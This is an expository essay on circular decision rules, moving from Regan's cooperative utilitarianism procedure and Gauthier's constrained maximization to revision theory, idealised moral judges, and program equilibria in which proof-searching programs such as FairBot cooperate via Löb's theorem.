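| 0 | His partners are Poof and Clod | |
| 1 | He removes nobody | |
| 2 | The group is all three, with no outsiders | The group is Whiff and Poof, and Clod is an outsider |
| 3 | He has no outsiders to consider | Clod holds back |
| 4 | The best plan is for all three to push, for 12 | The best plan is for both to hold back, for 6 |
| 5 | Clod made a mistake at step 4, so Whiff removes him and returns to step 2 | Poof has made no mistake, so Whiff goes on |
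| 6 | | Poof is not going back to step 2, so Whiff goes on |
| 7 | | He holds back |

Clod survives step 1 because there is nothing wrong with the form of his decision-making. He takes his bad plan to step 5, where he assumes that the others have made the same plan and finds no mistakes. At step 6 he wrongly believes that they are finishing too, so he goes on to step 7 and holds back, as his plan requires. By then his second mistake makes no difference, because Whiff and Poof have both removed him for the first.

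Poof's passes are the same as Whiff's with the names exchanged, so both hold back and the outcome is worth 6, the most the two could get given what Clod did. If Clod had planned correctly and made no other mistake, he would have stayed in the group, and all three would have pushed and got 12.

FS#2 would have dealt with this case too, since it includes a check on the plan. But suppose Clod plans correctly, then wrongly decides at the checking step that Poof has made a mistake. He drops Poof, makes a new plan in which he holds back, and acts on it. Under FS#2, Whiff and Poof check Clod's work up to his first plan, find no mistakes, and push, so they get 0.

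Under P, Whiff and Poof also find nothing wrong when they first reach step 5. At step 6, though, each sees that Clod is going back to step 2, so both go back too. Because both are going back, neither removes the other. When they return to step 5, Clod's false belief is at a previous step, so they remove him. On their third pass they plan as a pair, hold back, and get 6.

### Why the checks do not form a circle

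P would be circular if what an agent ought to conclude at some step depended on what she ought to conclude at that same step. This could happen at steps 1, 5 and 6, where agents consider one another's decision-making. At step 1, Whiff has to consider what Poof does at later steps. This would be circular if Whiff had to know what Poof *ought* to decide later, because Poof's right decision at step 5 depends partly on whether Whiff got step 1 right. Regan avoids this by limiting step 1 to a formal check of whether Poof's moves match Poof's own beliefs, even if those beliefs are false.

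At step 5, Whiff does have to judge whether Poof's beliefs are correct, but only the beliefs Poof holds at previous steps. "Previous" refers to the order of the steps in the procedure, since one agent might deliberate on Monday and the other on Friday. Regan imagines an agent listing her steps as she goes. In the first Clod case, Whiff's complete list would be 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. He compares each partner's list with his own, up to the point he has reached. If the lists diverge, the partner has failed to attempt a previous step.

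At step 6, Whiff considers how many times each partner goes through step 2 in total. This requires him to look ahead to what the partners do, but not to know what they ought to do. He could count Poof's passes through step 2 even if Poof made more of them than he should. At step 4\*, by contrast, Whiff had to know whether Poof was making a mistake, which he could not determine without knowing what Poof ought to be doing.

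The harder cases arise because the work an agent reviews at step 5 includes other people's work at steps 1 and 6, and some of that work is about her. In Regan's example, Jones is at step 5, reviewing what Smith did at an earlier step 6. Smith had to determine whether Jones would go back to step 2 again, so it might seem that Jones has to predict how often she will return to step 2 from now on.

Jones doesn't, provided she has followed P correctly. If Smith is still her partner, their lists matched up to the step 6 that she is reviewing, so at that point they had passed through step 2 the same number of times. She has since passed through step 2 at least once more to reach her current step, so she already knows that Smith should have expected her to go back.

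When Jones reviews Smith's work at step 1, she faces a real difficulty. Smith had to judge the form of her entire decision-making process, including what she does at steps 6 and 7, which she has not yet reached. To know whether he judged correctly, she would have to know how the rest of her own deliberation will go.

Regan repairs this by changing an instruction so that, if Smith removed Jones at step 1, Jones is to *assume* that he made a mistake. In effect, she assumes that she will never commit the kind of formal error that would have justified her removal. If she never does, the assumption is true, and she reaches the same conclusions as she would have with full knowledge of her later steps. If she does commit such an error, she may wrongly drop Smith as well, but this further mistake doesn't matter because she fails to satisfy P in any case.

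This works because P has to guarantee good results only for those who satisfy it. Jones assumes that she will be reliable in the future, and if she is going to make a mistake, the revised instruction won't help her find out. The same people satisfy P as before, and they take the same steps. Regan left the change out of his official statement of P because it would have made P longer and less symmetrical, and he would still have had to explain why it was there.

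More layers of review add nothing new. Suppose Jones has to assess Smith's earlier opinion of an even earlier judgement that Brown made about her. If she has made no mistake, she has already assessed Brown's judgement directly and can reuse her answer.

Jones also never has to assess Smith's prediction of what she will finally do. At step 3, Smith is supposed to consider only outsiders' behaviour. If he treated Jones as an outsider, he must have removed her earlier, and she will have removed him when she reviewed that decision. If he hadn't removed her but predicted her act anyway, he misapplied step 3, and she can remove him for that without checking whether his prediction was right.

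Sobel remarks that "circularities" threaten CU, and that similar ones threaten models of rational choice like David Gauthier's, in which agents try to co-operate with fellow co-operators without losing much to everyone else. P shows that one can avoid these circularities, but the procedure has to be written carefully. If step 1 required agents to check whether one another's later beliefs were *true*, the procedure would be circular again.

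### Proving that P ends and gives the best result

P contains loops, so Regan has to show that it never requires an agent to take infinitely many steps. Each return from step 5 removes at least one partner, and there are finitely many agents, so this can happen only finitely many times. A return from step 6 need not remove anybody. But no agent can carry out infinitely many steps, so all the others must eventually stop, and P directs the remaining agent to stop within about ten steps of the last of them.

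Regan anticipates the complaint that this argument is suspiciously practical, since it relies on other agents eventually being unable to continue. He replies that he ruled out the endless series of checks because it is logically impossible for an agent to complete infinitely many steps, and that he may appeal to the same impossibility here. His reply seems fair, but the argument sets no maximum number of passes, and P leaves open when a group of its followers will stop.

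To prove that P is adaptable, he considers the *satisfiers*, the agents who make no mistakes in applying it. They all start with everyone in the group. A satisfier removes agents only for getting something wrong, so no satisfier ever removes another. Their lists of partners differ slightly because nobody is on his own list, but each satisfier and his partners together make up the same group. So the satisfiers find the same facts about outsiders, make the same plan, and remove the same people at step 5.

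When they reach step 6, there are four apparent possibilities:

- At least two members of the group go back to step 2. Every satisfier then sees at least one partner going back, so all the satisfiers go back together.
- Exactly one member goes back, and he is not a satisfier. This can't happen, because every satisfier would see him and would have to go back too.
- Exactly one member goes back, and he is a satisfier. This can't happen either, because he would see no partner going back and would have to go on to step 7.
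- Nobody goes back. All the satisfiers then go on to step 7, and so does everyone else in the group.

So the satisfiers act only when everyone left in the group is ready to act. By then they have checked that all the members made the same correct plan, and they have removed anyone who wouldn't carry out his own plan. The group therefore carries out the best plan available to it, given what outsiders do. The satisfiers belong to this group, so if they could have done better while everyone else's behaviour stayed the same, the group could have done better too. The satisfiers have therefore done the best they can, which is what adaptability requires.

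We still have to show that the final group contains only satisfiers. Its members made no mistakes up to their last plan. After that, each moved on from steps 5 and 6 only if he believed that no partner had made a mistake and that none was going back. In the final group both beliefs are true. Each member then does his part, so he has followed P correctly from beginning to end.

Before counting Poof as a co-operator, Whiff never directly asks whether Poof will push. He checks at step 1 that Poof will act on his own latest plan, whatever it turns out to be, and at step 5 that Poof has planned correctly. Regan suggests that a co-operator therefore needs less information than someone applying AU, or at least different information. It is doubtful that Whiff needs less, since he has to be right about every step of Poof's deliberation, and from this he could easily work out what Poof will do. But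 he plans for both of them, knowing that Poof is doing the same, rather than taking Poof's act as given and responding to it.

Regan doesn't equate CU with P, which is more detailed than CU needs to be. He could have defined or ordered some of P's steps differently and still proved the same results. But P shows that the five-step sketch misleadingly presented the steps as a single sequence. Each time the co-operators discover a mistake, the group shrinks, they have more outsiders to consider, and the best plan may change. So they have to keep identifying co-operators, finding out what everyone else does and revising the plan until they discover no more mistakes and all stop together.

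## Counting the answers a circular rule allows

Regan wrote P so that no step depends on its own result, but many other rules are circular. We can assess such a rule by writing what it requires of each agent as a function of what it requires of the others, and then checking whether each possible assignment of acts is a fixed point. Two agents with two acts each have four possible assignments, while ten such agents have 1,024. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) contains a much-discussed rule of this kind.

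### Constrained maximization

Gauthier wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to be moral. His hardest case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual co-operation to mutual defection. The table gives one version, with Whiff's utility listed before Poof's. These numbers measure what each agent wants for himself, unlike those in Regan's table.

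| | Poof co-operates | Poof defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff co-operates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Whiff defects** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A *straightforward maximizer* always chooses the act with the highest expected utility for himself. Two of them will both defect and get 2 each. Gauthier argued that they would do better as *constrained maximizers*, who co-operate with people disposed to do the same.

*Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) quotes the full definition, which has two clauses. In the definition, a "joint strategy" is a plan that gives everyone a part.

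1. A constrained maximizer is conditionally disposed to act on a joint strategy if it passes two tests. The utility she would expect if everyone acted on it must be no less than she would expect if everyone chose individually. It must also come close to what she would expect from the outcome that Gauthier's theory of rational bargaining selects.
2. She actually acts on this disposition if she expects more utility from doing so than she would expect if everyone chose individually.

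Mintoff points out that any adequate theory of bargaining selects mutual co-operation in a simple dilemma, so both agents have the conditional disposition. Whether they act on it depends on clause 2. Gauthier explains that a constrained maximizer must estimate how likely the others are to co-operate and then work out what she would get by co-operating herself.

Let *p* be the probability Whiff assigns to Poof co-operating. If Whiff co-operates, his expected utility is 3 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), or 3*p*. If both chose individually, he would get 2. So he co-operates when 3*p* > 2, that is, when he thinks Poof is more than two-thirds likely to co-operate. If either knows what the other will do, he does the same.

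The disposition therefore has two fixed points, one in which both agents co-operate and one in which both defect. This improves on straightforward maximization, which leads only to mutual defection. But it doesn't guarantee co-operation, and it puts them in much the same position as two act-utilitarians with Regan's buttons.

### "I will if you will"

Richmond Campbell made this objection in 1988. He imagined two constrained maximizers who recognise each other in a prisoner's dilemma. Each is ready to co-operate if the other will, so both will co-operate if each expects the other to. Campbell asked, "But how are we any closer to a decision?"

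More knowledge of each other's dispositions doesn't help. Even if Whiff can see Poof's disposition perfectly, he learns only that Poof will do whatever Poof expects Whiff to do. To predict what Poof will do, Whiff would also have to know what Poof expects of him, and that depends on what Poof thinks Whiff expects.

Holly Smith made a related criticism in 1991, arguing that Gauthier's definition doesn't ensure that two constrained maximizers will co-operate, even if they know each other's dispositions. This also threatens Gauthier's argument that agents benefit from becoming constrained maximizers, because we can't tell how much they benefit without knowing which fixed point they will reach.

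Sobel (1993) illustrates the problem with a three-person dilemma in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*. Level is a straightforward maximizer and will confess. Row and Column are constrained maximizers. If both hold out, Row expects a utility of 3. If all three confess, Row and Column get 2 each, and either would get only 1 by holding out alone. In the case where Row and Column both hold out, if Row had been a straightforward maximizer, he would have confessed, Column would then have confessed too, and Row would have got 2 instead of 3. Sobel uses the case against Gauthier's claim that co-operation benefits people only if they exclude straightforward maximizers from it.

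With the same payoffs, Row and Column can also both confess and still be constrained maximizers. If each expects the other to confess, neither will stay silent, because he would get 1 instead of 2. In that case Row gains nothing from being a constrained maximizer. Whether the disposition is worth having therefore depends on whether the two confess, which the disposition leaves open.

In an earlier paper on Gauthier, Sobel described problems in which constrained maximizers might be unable to decide at all. Suppose two people could reach two good outcomes. One is worth 4 to Row and 3 to Column, and the other is worth 3 to Row and 4 to Column. If they fail to co-ordinate, both get 0. If they chose individually, each would be somewhat more likely to aim for their preferred outcome, say with probability 4/7. They would reach each good outcome with probability 12/49, so each would expect (12/49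 × 4) + (12/49 × 3), or about 1.7.

Either good outcome is better than that for both people, so each has reason to join a plan for one of them. But Row can't tell which plan to join until she estimates what Column will do, and Column needs to estimate what Row will do for the same reason. Sobel thought the difficulty might be especially severe for agents who are transparent to each other. An ordinary person might guess from the other's habits, but if Row knows only that Column is waiting for an estimate of what Row will do, she has no basis for her own estimate.

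### Ways of getting to one answer

Gauthier's defenders could make co-operation depend on what the other person is like, instead of on what he will do. *Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh 1989) reports that Campbell understands the disposition as a stable reflex to co-operate with anyone who has a similar reflex. If Whiff and Poof both have the reflex and can see it in each other, they both co-operate, and mutual defection is no longer a fixed point.

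This works only if we can identify the reflex. Suppose we define it as the reflex of co-operating with people who have it. Then whether Poof has it depends on whether he would co-operate with Whiff if Whiff had it, and likewise for Whiff. The circularity is now in their dispositions instead of their acts. To remove it, we would have to identify the reflex some other way, perhaps by the brain mechanism that produces it.

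MacIntosh has a different worry about reflexes, that behaviour forced by a permanent mechanism is neither voluntary nor rational in the sense Gauthier wanted. He prefers to interpret constrained maximization as a new preference for co-operating with people who share that preference. The preference has to be strong enough to make co-operating with a co-operative partner better than exploiting him.

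In the table above, this means co-operating must bring Whiff more than 1 unit of extra satisfaction, since exploiting Poof yields 4 and mutual co-operation yields 3. But if it brings him 1.5 and Poof defects, Whiff gets 1.5 by co-operating and 2 by defecting, so mutual defection is still a fixed point. The preference has to be worth more than 2 to eliminate that fixed point. Whiff will then co-operate with anyone who shares his preference, whatever that person does, and the agents are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. MacIntosh accepts that on his interpretation co-operation isn't really a constraint, because the agents are doing what they most want to do.

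Another possibility is to let people make agreements. Sobel considered revising constrained maximization to let its followers choose a plan by explicit agreement, which would help Row and Column choose between their two good outcomes. He noted that this would make it less like CU, which is meant to work without agreements. An agreement may also give each person a reason to expect the other to co-operate. But if each is disposed to keep it only if the other will, both breaking it is still consistent with their dispositions. The agreement rules this out only if they are disposed to keep it whether or not the other will.

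The philosopher Peter Danielson replaced Gauthier's definition with more explicit strategies. His *conditional co-operator* co-operates with those who would co-operate with it. His *reciprocal co-operator* co-operates only if the other will co-operate when it does and won't when it doesn't. It therefore exploits unconditional co-operators, while a conditional co-operator does not. Gauthier's phrase about people disposed to do likewise doesn't clearly distinguish these strategies.

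Danielson's versions make it easier to see what each agent has to find out. Suppose Poof follows a fixed table of replies, co-operating if Whiff co-operates and defecting if Whiff defects. If Whiff is a conditional or reciprocal co-operator, he can read this table and will co-operate. If Poof has no fixed table and is also testing Whiff, each has to work out how the other's test of him will turn out, and the reasoning is circular again. Strategies written as computer programs need some way to stop this mutual testing.

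### Going round the circle

These repairs are meant to reduce the number of answers. One could instead reject circular rules altogether, as Bertrand Russell's "vicious-circle principle" might suggest. Under this principle, nothing that involves a whole collection can be a member of that collection. Russell used it to block paradoxes by restricting which definitions are legitimate.

The logicians Gupta and Belnap took the opposite view in their *revision theory*, on which circular definitions can be legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions gives a simple case, in which the property G applies to

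- Socrates;
- Plato, if Plato is G;
- Aristotle, if Aristotle is not G;
- and nothing else.

The definition clearly applies to Socrates and clearly doesn't apply to Cleopatra. If we suppose that Plato is G, the definition implies that he is, and if we suppose that he isn't, it implies that he isn't. Either supposition about Aristotle leads to its opposite. So a circular definition can give clear results in most cases and fail in a few. A moral theory might do the same, and its failure over one pair of buttons wouldn't show that it gives no answers about promises.

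Gupta's *Finite Circular Definitions* explains how to work out what a circular definition implies. The procedure starts with any hypothesis about which things the definition applies to, uses the definition to revise that hypothesis, then revises the result, and so on. Some hypotheses eventually recur and others disappear for good. If revision always leads to recurring hypotheses within a fixed number of steps, a statement follows from the definition if it is true on every recurring hypothesis.

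One of his examples can be restated with buttons. Suppose Whiff must push if at least one of the two agents pushes, and Poof must push if neither does. If we start from the hypothesis that neither pushes, the rule returns "only Poof pushes". Applying the rule to that result gives "only Whiff pushes", which the rule then leaves unchanged. The hypothesis that both push also leads to "only Whiff pushes". So this rule is circular but has exactly one answer, and applying it repeatedly reaches that answer from any starting hypothesis.

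A more cautious method would accept an output only if it followed whatever the other outputs were. Gupta points out that this method would never settle his example, because some hypotheses lead to one result and some to the other. The revision theory settles the example by considering which hypotheses survive repeated revision.

### Rational acts and two worked cycles

Gupta credits André Chapuis with using circular definitions to build theories of rational choice in games. Bruni's *Course notes on finite games and rational choice* (2018) develops the idea for two-player games with no ties between a player's possible replies. An act is rational for one player if it is the best reply to an act that is rational for the other. This definition is circular, but we can start with a hypothesis about which act is rational for each player, then revise it by replacing each player's act with the best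 reply to the other's. A pair of acts is a fixed point of this revision exactly when it is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither player would gain by changing their act alone.

Bruni gives a variation on the prisoner's dilemma in which both players get −5 if they confess and −2 if neither does. If only one confesses, that player gets −3 and the other gets −10. Confessing is the best reply to confessing, and staying silent is the best reply to silence, so there are two equilibria. Both players prefer the silent one, but Bruni observes that nothing in the concept of equilibrium favours it. Regan had made the same complaint about AU.

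The next table applies two rules to all four hypotheses about Whiff and Poof. Under the first rule, each pushes if and only if the other does. Under the second, Whiff matches Poof, while Poof does the opposite of Whiff.

| Hypothesis | Result if each matches the other | Result if Whiff matches and Poof opposes |
|---|---|---|
| Both push | Both push | Only Whiff pushes |
| Only Whiff pushes | Only Poof pushes | Neither pushes |
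| Neither pushes | Neither pushes | Only Poof pushes |
| Only Poof pushes | Only Whiff pushes | Both push |

The first rule is the earlier "do whatever the other agent does", which has two fixed points and a cycle of length two. All four hypotheses recur under it, so we can't infer anything from the revision theory about what either agent does, not even that they do the same thing, although they do at both fixed points.

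When Whiff matches and Poof opposes, the rule has no fixed point. Starting from "both push", it returns "only Whiff pushes", then "neither pushes", then "only Poof pushes", and then "both push" again. This cycle contains all four hypotheses. A rule that allowed the agents to push with a certain probability could have a fixed point here, but this rule requires definite acts.

The cycle of length two depends on revising both outputs at once. If we begin with "only Whiff pushes" and revise only Whiff's output, he no longer pushes, and we reach the fixed point at which neither agent pushes. If we revise Poof's output first instead, we reach the other fixed point, at which both push. Revising one output at a time breaks the cycle, but it gives no reason to begin with Whiff rather than Poof. The rule with a cycle of length four has no fixed point, so revising its outputs one at a time can't reach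 one in any order.

Sobel found the cycle of length two in a rule that Regan proposed for cases with several equally good patterns of behaviour. Roughly, the rule tells each agent to join whichever of these patterns would have the most participants once he had joined it. Suppose Row and Column each have two acts, and it would be equally good for both to do the first or both to do the second. Row is going to do the first and Column the second. The rule tells each to switch, but if both do, they still fail to match. Sobel thought the rule might incapacitate agents who know that they are both following it. Regan had shown only that if both agents actually satisfy the rule, they achieve one of the best patterns. This holds because both satisfy it only when they match.

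The rule with a cycle of length four is a counterexample to Bruni's claim that every two-player game without ties has an equilibrium. Suppose Whiff wants to match Poof and Poof wants to differ from Whiff. Neither has any ties between his replies, and their best replies are exactly those in the last column of the table. Bruni relies on a theorem that guarantees his method of revision leaves some set of acts unchanged, but not that this set contains exactly one act for each player. Here the only unchanged sets are the empty set and the set of all four acts, and neither singles out an act for either player. In a note to an earlier chapter, *Some Remarks on the Finite Theory of Revision* (Bruni, 2015), he mentions that the empty hypothesis is a fixed point of a similar game and excludes it from his account.

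In a case with finitely many agents and acts, AU always has at least one fixed point. Its followers all evaluate outcomes in the same way, so at least one pattern has the highest value, and no agent can improve on that pattern by changing his own act. AU's problem is that it may have too many fixed points. Gauthier's agents have different aims, so in general they aren't guaranteed to have a fixed point.

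Even when a circular rule has only one fixed point, repeatedly revising a guess may never reach it. If three people stand in a ring and each must push exactly when the person on her left pushes and the person on her right doesn't, the only fixed point is for nobody to push. But if we start by assuming that one person pushes and keep applying the rule, the push moves around the ring forever. Checking all eight possible assignments would find the fixed point.

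If there are finitely many agents and acts, there are only finitely many assignments, so the revisions must eventually repeat. They may never repeat if there are infinitely many agents. For example, if the agents are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and agent 0 must push while every other agent must push if the previous one does, the only consistent answer is that everyone pushes. If we start with nobody pushing, each revision adds one more agent who pushes, so no finite number of revisions reaches that answer. Gupta uses a definition of this kind to prove that no mechanical method can determine, for every circular definition, whether its revisions will always lead to recurring hypotheses within a fixed number of steps.

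### The judge who uses the word "right"

A different kind of circle appears in definitions of moral terms that appeal to an idealised judge. On one such definition, an act is right if I would judge it right after learning the relevant facts and thinking about them clearly for long enough. Critics object that my idealised self would use the word "right" in her thinking. If the word means what the definition says, she is asking what her own idealised self would judge right, who is asking the same question in turn.

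One reply is that the definition needs to pick out a person, and can do so without moral words. It can refer to my brain as it is now and specify changes, such as learning more and having time to reflect. We then look at which acts this person would call "right". The definition mentions that word without relying on its meaning, just as a linguist can record when people use a word before knowing what it means.

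Sobel's account of rational preferences avoids the circle more completely. On this account, a preference is rational if and only if it would eventually be stable during exhaustive reflection on its objects, ignoring the consequences of having it. A person's desire for wealth is rational if it would survive unlimited thought about wealth itself, even if she is sure that only people who don't want wealth ever get it. She never has to ask whether her preference is rational while reflecting. But it is harder to keep moral words out of a moral judge's thinking, since most people who wonder what to do are wondering partly about what is right.

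Defenders of the idealised judge can also allow her to use the word, and treat each use as a step in a computation. To decide whether breaking a certain promise is right, she may need to decide whether it is right to deceive the person she made it to. She applies the same procedure to that question, then uses the answer to judge the promise. Mathematicians define factorials in the same way. The factorial of 5 is 5 times the factorial of 4, which is 4 times the factorial of 3, and so on down to the factorial of 0, which is 1. This definition refers to factorials but isn't viciously circular, because each step uses a smaller number and the last step doesn't mention factorials.

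This reply succeeds if the judge's questions also come to an end, perhaps with considerations she can weigh without asking again what is right, such as how much the deceived person would suffer. But the definition doesn't guarantee this. If she judged euthanasia only by asking whether she would judge it right, either answer would confirm itself, as with Plato. If she called an act right exactly when she expected not to, each answer would undermine itself, as with Aristotle.

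Some defenders compare her verdict to a decision. A person who says "I'll take the job" makes the statement true by deciding, and would have made the opposite statement true by deciding the other way. The comparison explains why two self-confirming verdicts needn't involve a contradiction, but not why she reaches one rather than the other. Something else in her psychology must lead her to her verdict. If we can specify what it is, the computation no longer depends only on its own result.

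A drawback of the comparison is that a judge whose verdicts make acts right can't be wrong about them. Many people would rather think of an idealised judge as a very good detector of moral facts. That view avoids the circle, but the acts would then be right whatever she said, so we could use the formula to find out what is right but not to define it.

It might still be true in every possible case that an act is right if and only if a perfect judge would judge it right. Showing this kind of equivalence is enough to show that an ordinary definition applies to the correct things in all possible circumstances. Gupta and Belnap point out that it isn't enough for a circular definition. For example, "An act is right if and only if it is right" is true in every possible case, but nobody could use it to find out whether to keep a promise.

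Even if an idealised judge can reach a definite verdict on every question without circularity, "what my idealised self would judge right" may have more than one answer, because there are many ways to idealise a person. One version might learn the facts in a different order from another, or reflect for ten years instead of a hundred. Defenders expect reasonable ways of idealising someone to lead mostly to similar verdicts, but they admit that nobody has specified the ideal process exactly and that different versions will probably disagree on some moral questions.

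## Procedures that prove or simulate what other procedures do

Two constrained maximizers can see each other's dispositions perfectly and still be unable to decide, because each disposition depends on what the other person will do. Computer scientists and logicians have studied the same difficulty using programs instead of people. Each player submits a program that takes the text of the other player's program as input and outputs an act. The two texts determine everything the programs do, so neither player has to guess at the other's disposition.

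The most direct way to program "I will if you will" is to run the other player's program and copy its output. Suppose Whiff and Poof both submit such a program. Whiff's program starts simulating Poof's, which starts simulating Whiff's, and so on. Each simulation waits for the next, so neither program ever outputs an act. The rule "do whatever the other agent does" has two fixed points, but this computation reaches neither.

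A program can avoid the regress by comparing its source code with the other program's, by looking for a proof of what the other program will do, or by running the other program but sometimes stopping at random.

### Comparing texts

The oldest solution is a program that co-operates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit J. V. Howard with introducing the idea in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz with formalising it in 2004. The program has to refer to its own text, which it can do without vicious circularity because a standard programming technique lets a program reproduce its own text. It then only has to compare two strings, and that comparison always ends.

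A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two copies of the matching program co-operate, and each player gets 3. If Whiff submits any program with a different text, Poof's program defects and Whiff gets at most 2, the payoff for mutual defection, so he has no reason to switch.

Tennenholtz proved a much more general result, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses as its benchmark. Program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players' strategies could produce, as long as no player gets less than the others could hold him to. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if both players submit "always defect", neither gains by switching. The players can therefore end up with the worse pair of programs even though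 each program gives one answer.

Text matching is also fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that an irrelevant comment in one copy is enough to make two text-matching programs defect against each other. Similarly, two people who had learned CU from different textbooks would treat each other as outsiders. A programmer could add a list of acceptable texts, but would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

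### Co-operating on the strength of a proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study FairBot, a program that co-operates if it can prove that the other program will co-operate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. S can express claims about programs and proofs because numbers can encode both. If S proves only truths, FairBot never co-operates with a program that defects against it.

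Two FairBots co-operate with each other, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is less obvious, since each program needs a proof that the other will co-operate, and both searches seem bound to fail. Critch put a version of this problem to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none answered it correctly with a valid argument at the first attempt.

Here □φ means that S proves φ. Löb's theorem is that if S proves "□φ → φ", then S proves φ. The premise claims only that φ is true if it is provable, yet S can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway. If φ is a contradiction, "□φ → φ" amounts to the claim that S is consistent. Levine (2026) therefore notes in *Math for AI safety* that Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency is a special case of Löb's theorem.

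The proof relies on three facts about S:

- If S proves a statement, S also proves that it is provable.
- S proves that if an implication and its antecedent are both provable, so is its consequent.
- S proves that if a statement is provable, then it is provably provable.

It also needs a sentence ψ that S proves to be equivalent to "□ψ → φ". Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences supplies one. Now suppose S proves □φ → φ. Then it also proves each of the following:

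1. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), because ψ is provably equivalent to □ψ → φ.
2. □ψ → □□ψ, by the third fact.
3. □ψ → □φ, from steps 1 and 2, by the second fact.
4. □ψ → φ, from step 3 and the assumption that S proves □φ → φ.
5. ψ, because it is equivalent to step 4.
6. □ψ, because S has now proved ψ.
7. φ, from steps 4 and 6.

To apply this to two FairBots, let A be the statement that Whiff's program co-operates and B the statement that Poof's does. The programs need not have the same text. S can prove from their texts that □A → B and □B → A, since each program co-operates if there is a proof that the other will. If S proved "A and B", it would also prove A and B separately, so both programs would co-operate. This reasoning can be formalized in S, so S proves □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, S proves "A and B". Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs co-operate.

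This argument doesn't use the fact that mutual co-operation is better than mutual defection. The programs co-operate because co-operation is the act that requires a proof. If each program instead co-operates unless it can prove that the other will defect, the same argument with the acts exchanged shows that both defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use this symmetry between the acts to work out several pairings. So Löb's theorem doesn't explain why agents should aim for the better fixed point. The programmer's choice of which act needs a proof determines which fixed point the programs reach.

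### Working out the output level by level

Referring to proofs also changes the single-agent rules that had either no fixed point or two. "Do what this rule outputs" had two, but its counterpart, "push if S proves that this rule outputs 'push'", has only one possible result. By Löb's theorem, the rule outputs "push".

The counterpart of "do the opposite of what this rule outputs" is "push if S proves that this rule outputs 'do not push', and otherwise do not push". If S proved that the rule outputs "do not push", the rule would output "push", and S would have proved something false. So S doesn't prove it, and the rule outputs "do not push". The output is definite, though S can't prove what it is.

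Barasz and colleagues generalise this to a class of programs called *modal agents*. A modal agent acts according to a formula that can mention what programs do only within claims about what is provable. The formula can refer to how the opponent acts toward the agent itself and toward certain simpler programs. FairBot is a modal agent, but the text-matching program isn't, because it can respond differently to two programs that always behave alike. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that the formulas for any two modal agents have exactly one joint solution, so each agent has exactly one output.

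We can find the solution in stages, called levels and numbered from 0. At each level, □φ counts as true if φ is true at every lower level. There is nothing below level 0, so every claim of provability counts as true there, even an absurd one. At later levels, we need only the results already worked out.

Suppose Whiff's program pushes only if it can prove that Poof's program pushes, while Poof's program pushes unless it can prove that Whiff's doesn't.

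| Level | Whiff's program | Poof's program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pushes, because every claim of provability counts as true | Does not push, for the same reason |
| 1 | Does not push, because Poof's did not push at level 0 | Pushes, because Whiff's pushed at level 0 |
| 2 | Does not push, because Poof's did not push at level 0 | Pushes, because Whiff's pushed at level 0 |

A provability claim that is false at one level is also false at every higher level. The two programs contain finitely many of these claims, so the results must eventually stop changing. If every claim has the same truth value at two successive levels, it keeps that value at all higher levels. Here this happens at levels 1 and 2, so Whiff's program doesn't push and Poof's does. Two FairBots would both push at level 0, and therefore also at every higher level.

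On Regan's table, this pairing is worth 0. Poof's program pushes, so Whiff's program would have done better to push too, but S can't prove that Poof's program will push. Duclaux and colleagues solved an open problem by proving that the same thing happens when both programs search only for proofs up to a fixed length.

FairBot also co-operates with a program that always co-operates, although in a prisoner's dilemma it could get more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which before co-operating also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot co-operates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always co-operate.

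PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger system than S for the second proof, which shows that the other program defects against the constant defector. FairBot defects there only because its search for a proof fails, and S can't prove that the search fails without the added assumption that S is consistent. PrudentBot's extra caution makes no sense for people who share a goal. With Regan's buttons, PrudentBot wouldn't push when the other program always pushes, so the two would get 0 instead of 10.

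### Proofs of limited length

If FairBot searches through proofs of every length and no proof exists, its search never ends. Critch therefore considers FairBot_k, which searches only for proofs of at most *k* symbols and defects if it finds none. This program always halts, but Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it directly, because the proof of mutual co-operation might be too long for it to find.

Critch's version of the theorem takes proof length into account. Let p(k) be the statement that two copies of FairBot_k co-operate. S can prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, then p(k) is true. Given some conditions on how S encodes proofs, S therefore proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

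This works mainly because one general proof covers all sufficiently large values of *k*. Applying it to a particular value takes only a few extra symbols, roughly in proportion to the number of digits in *k*. Raising the budget from a thousand symbols to a million adds only three digits to *k*. So for large enough *k*, the proof fits within the budget, and both searches find it.

The result also covers programs with different texts and budgets, if each co-operates when it finds a proof and allows enough extra length for an opponent with a long text. Levine describes the size of the threshold as an open question, so a programmer can't work out from the theorem how large a budget to choose.

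Limits on length also make it harder to reason about searches that fail. Suppose a program pushes if it finds a proof in S, at most *k* symbols long, that it will not push. Finding such a proof would make its conclusion false, so if S is sound, the search fails and the program doesn't push. We have just proved this, but any proof of it in S must be longer than *k* symbols, or the program would have found it. Duclaux and colleagues emphasise that showing that a search fails can take a longer proof than the search allows.

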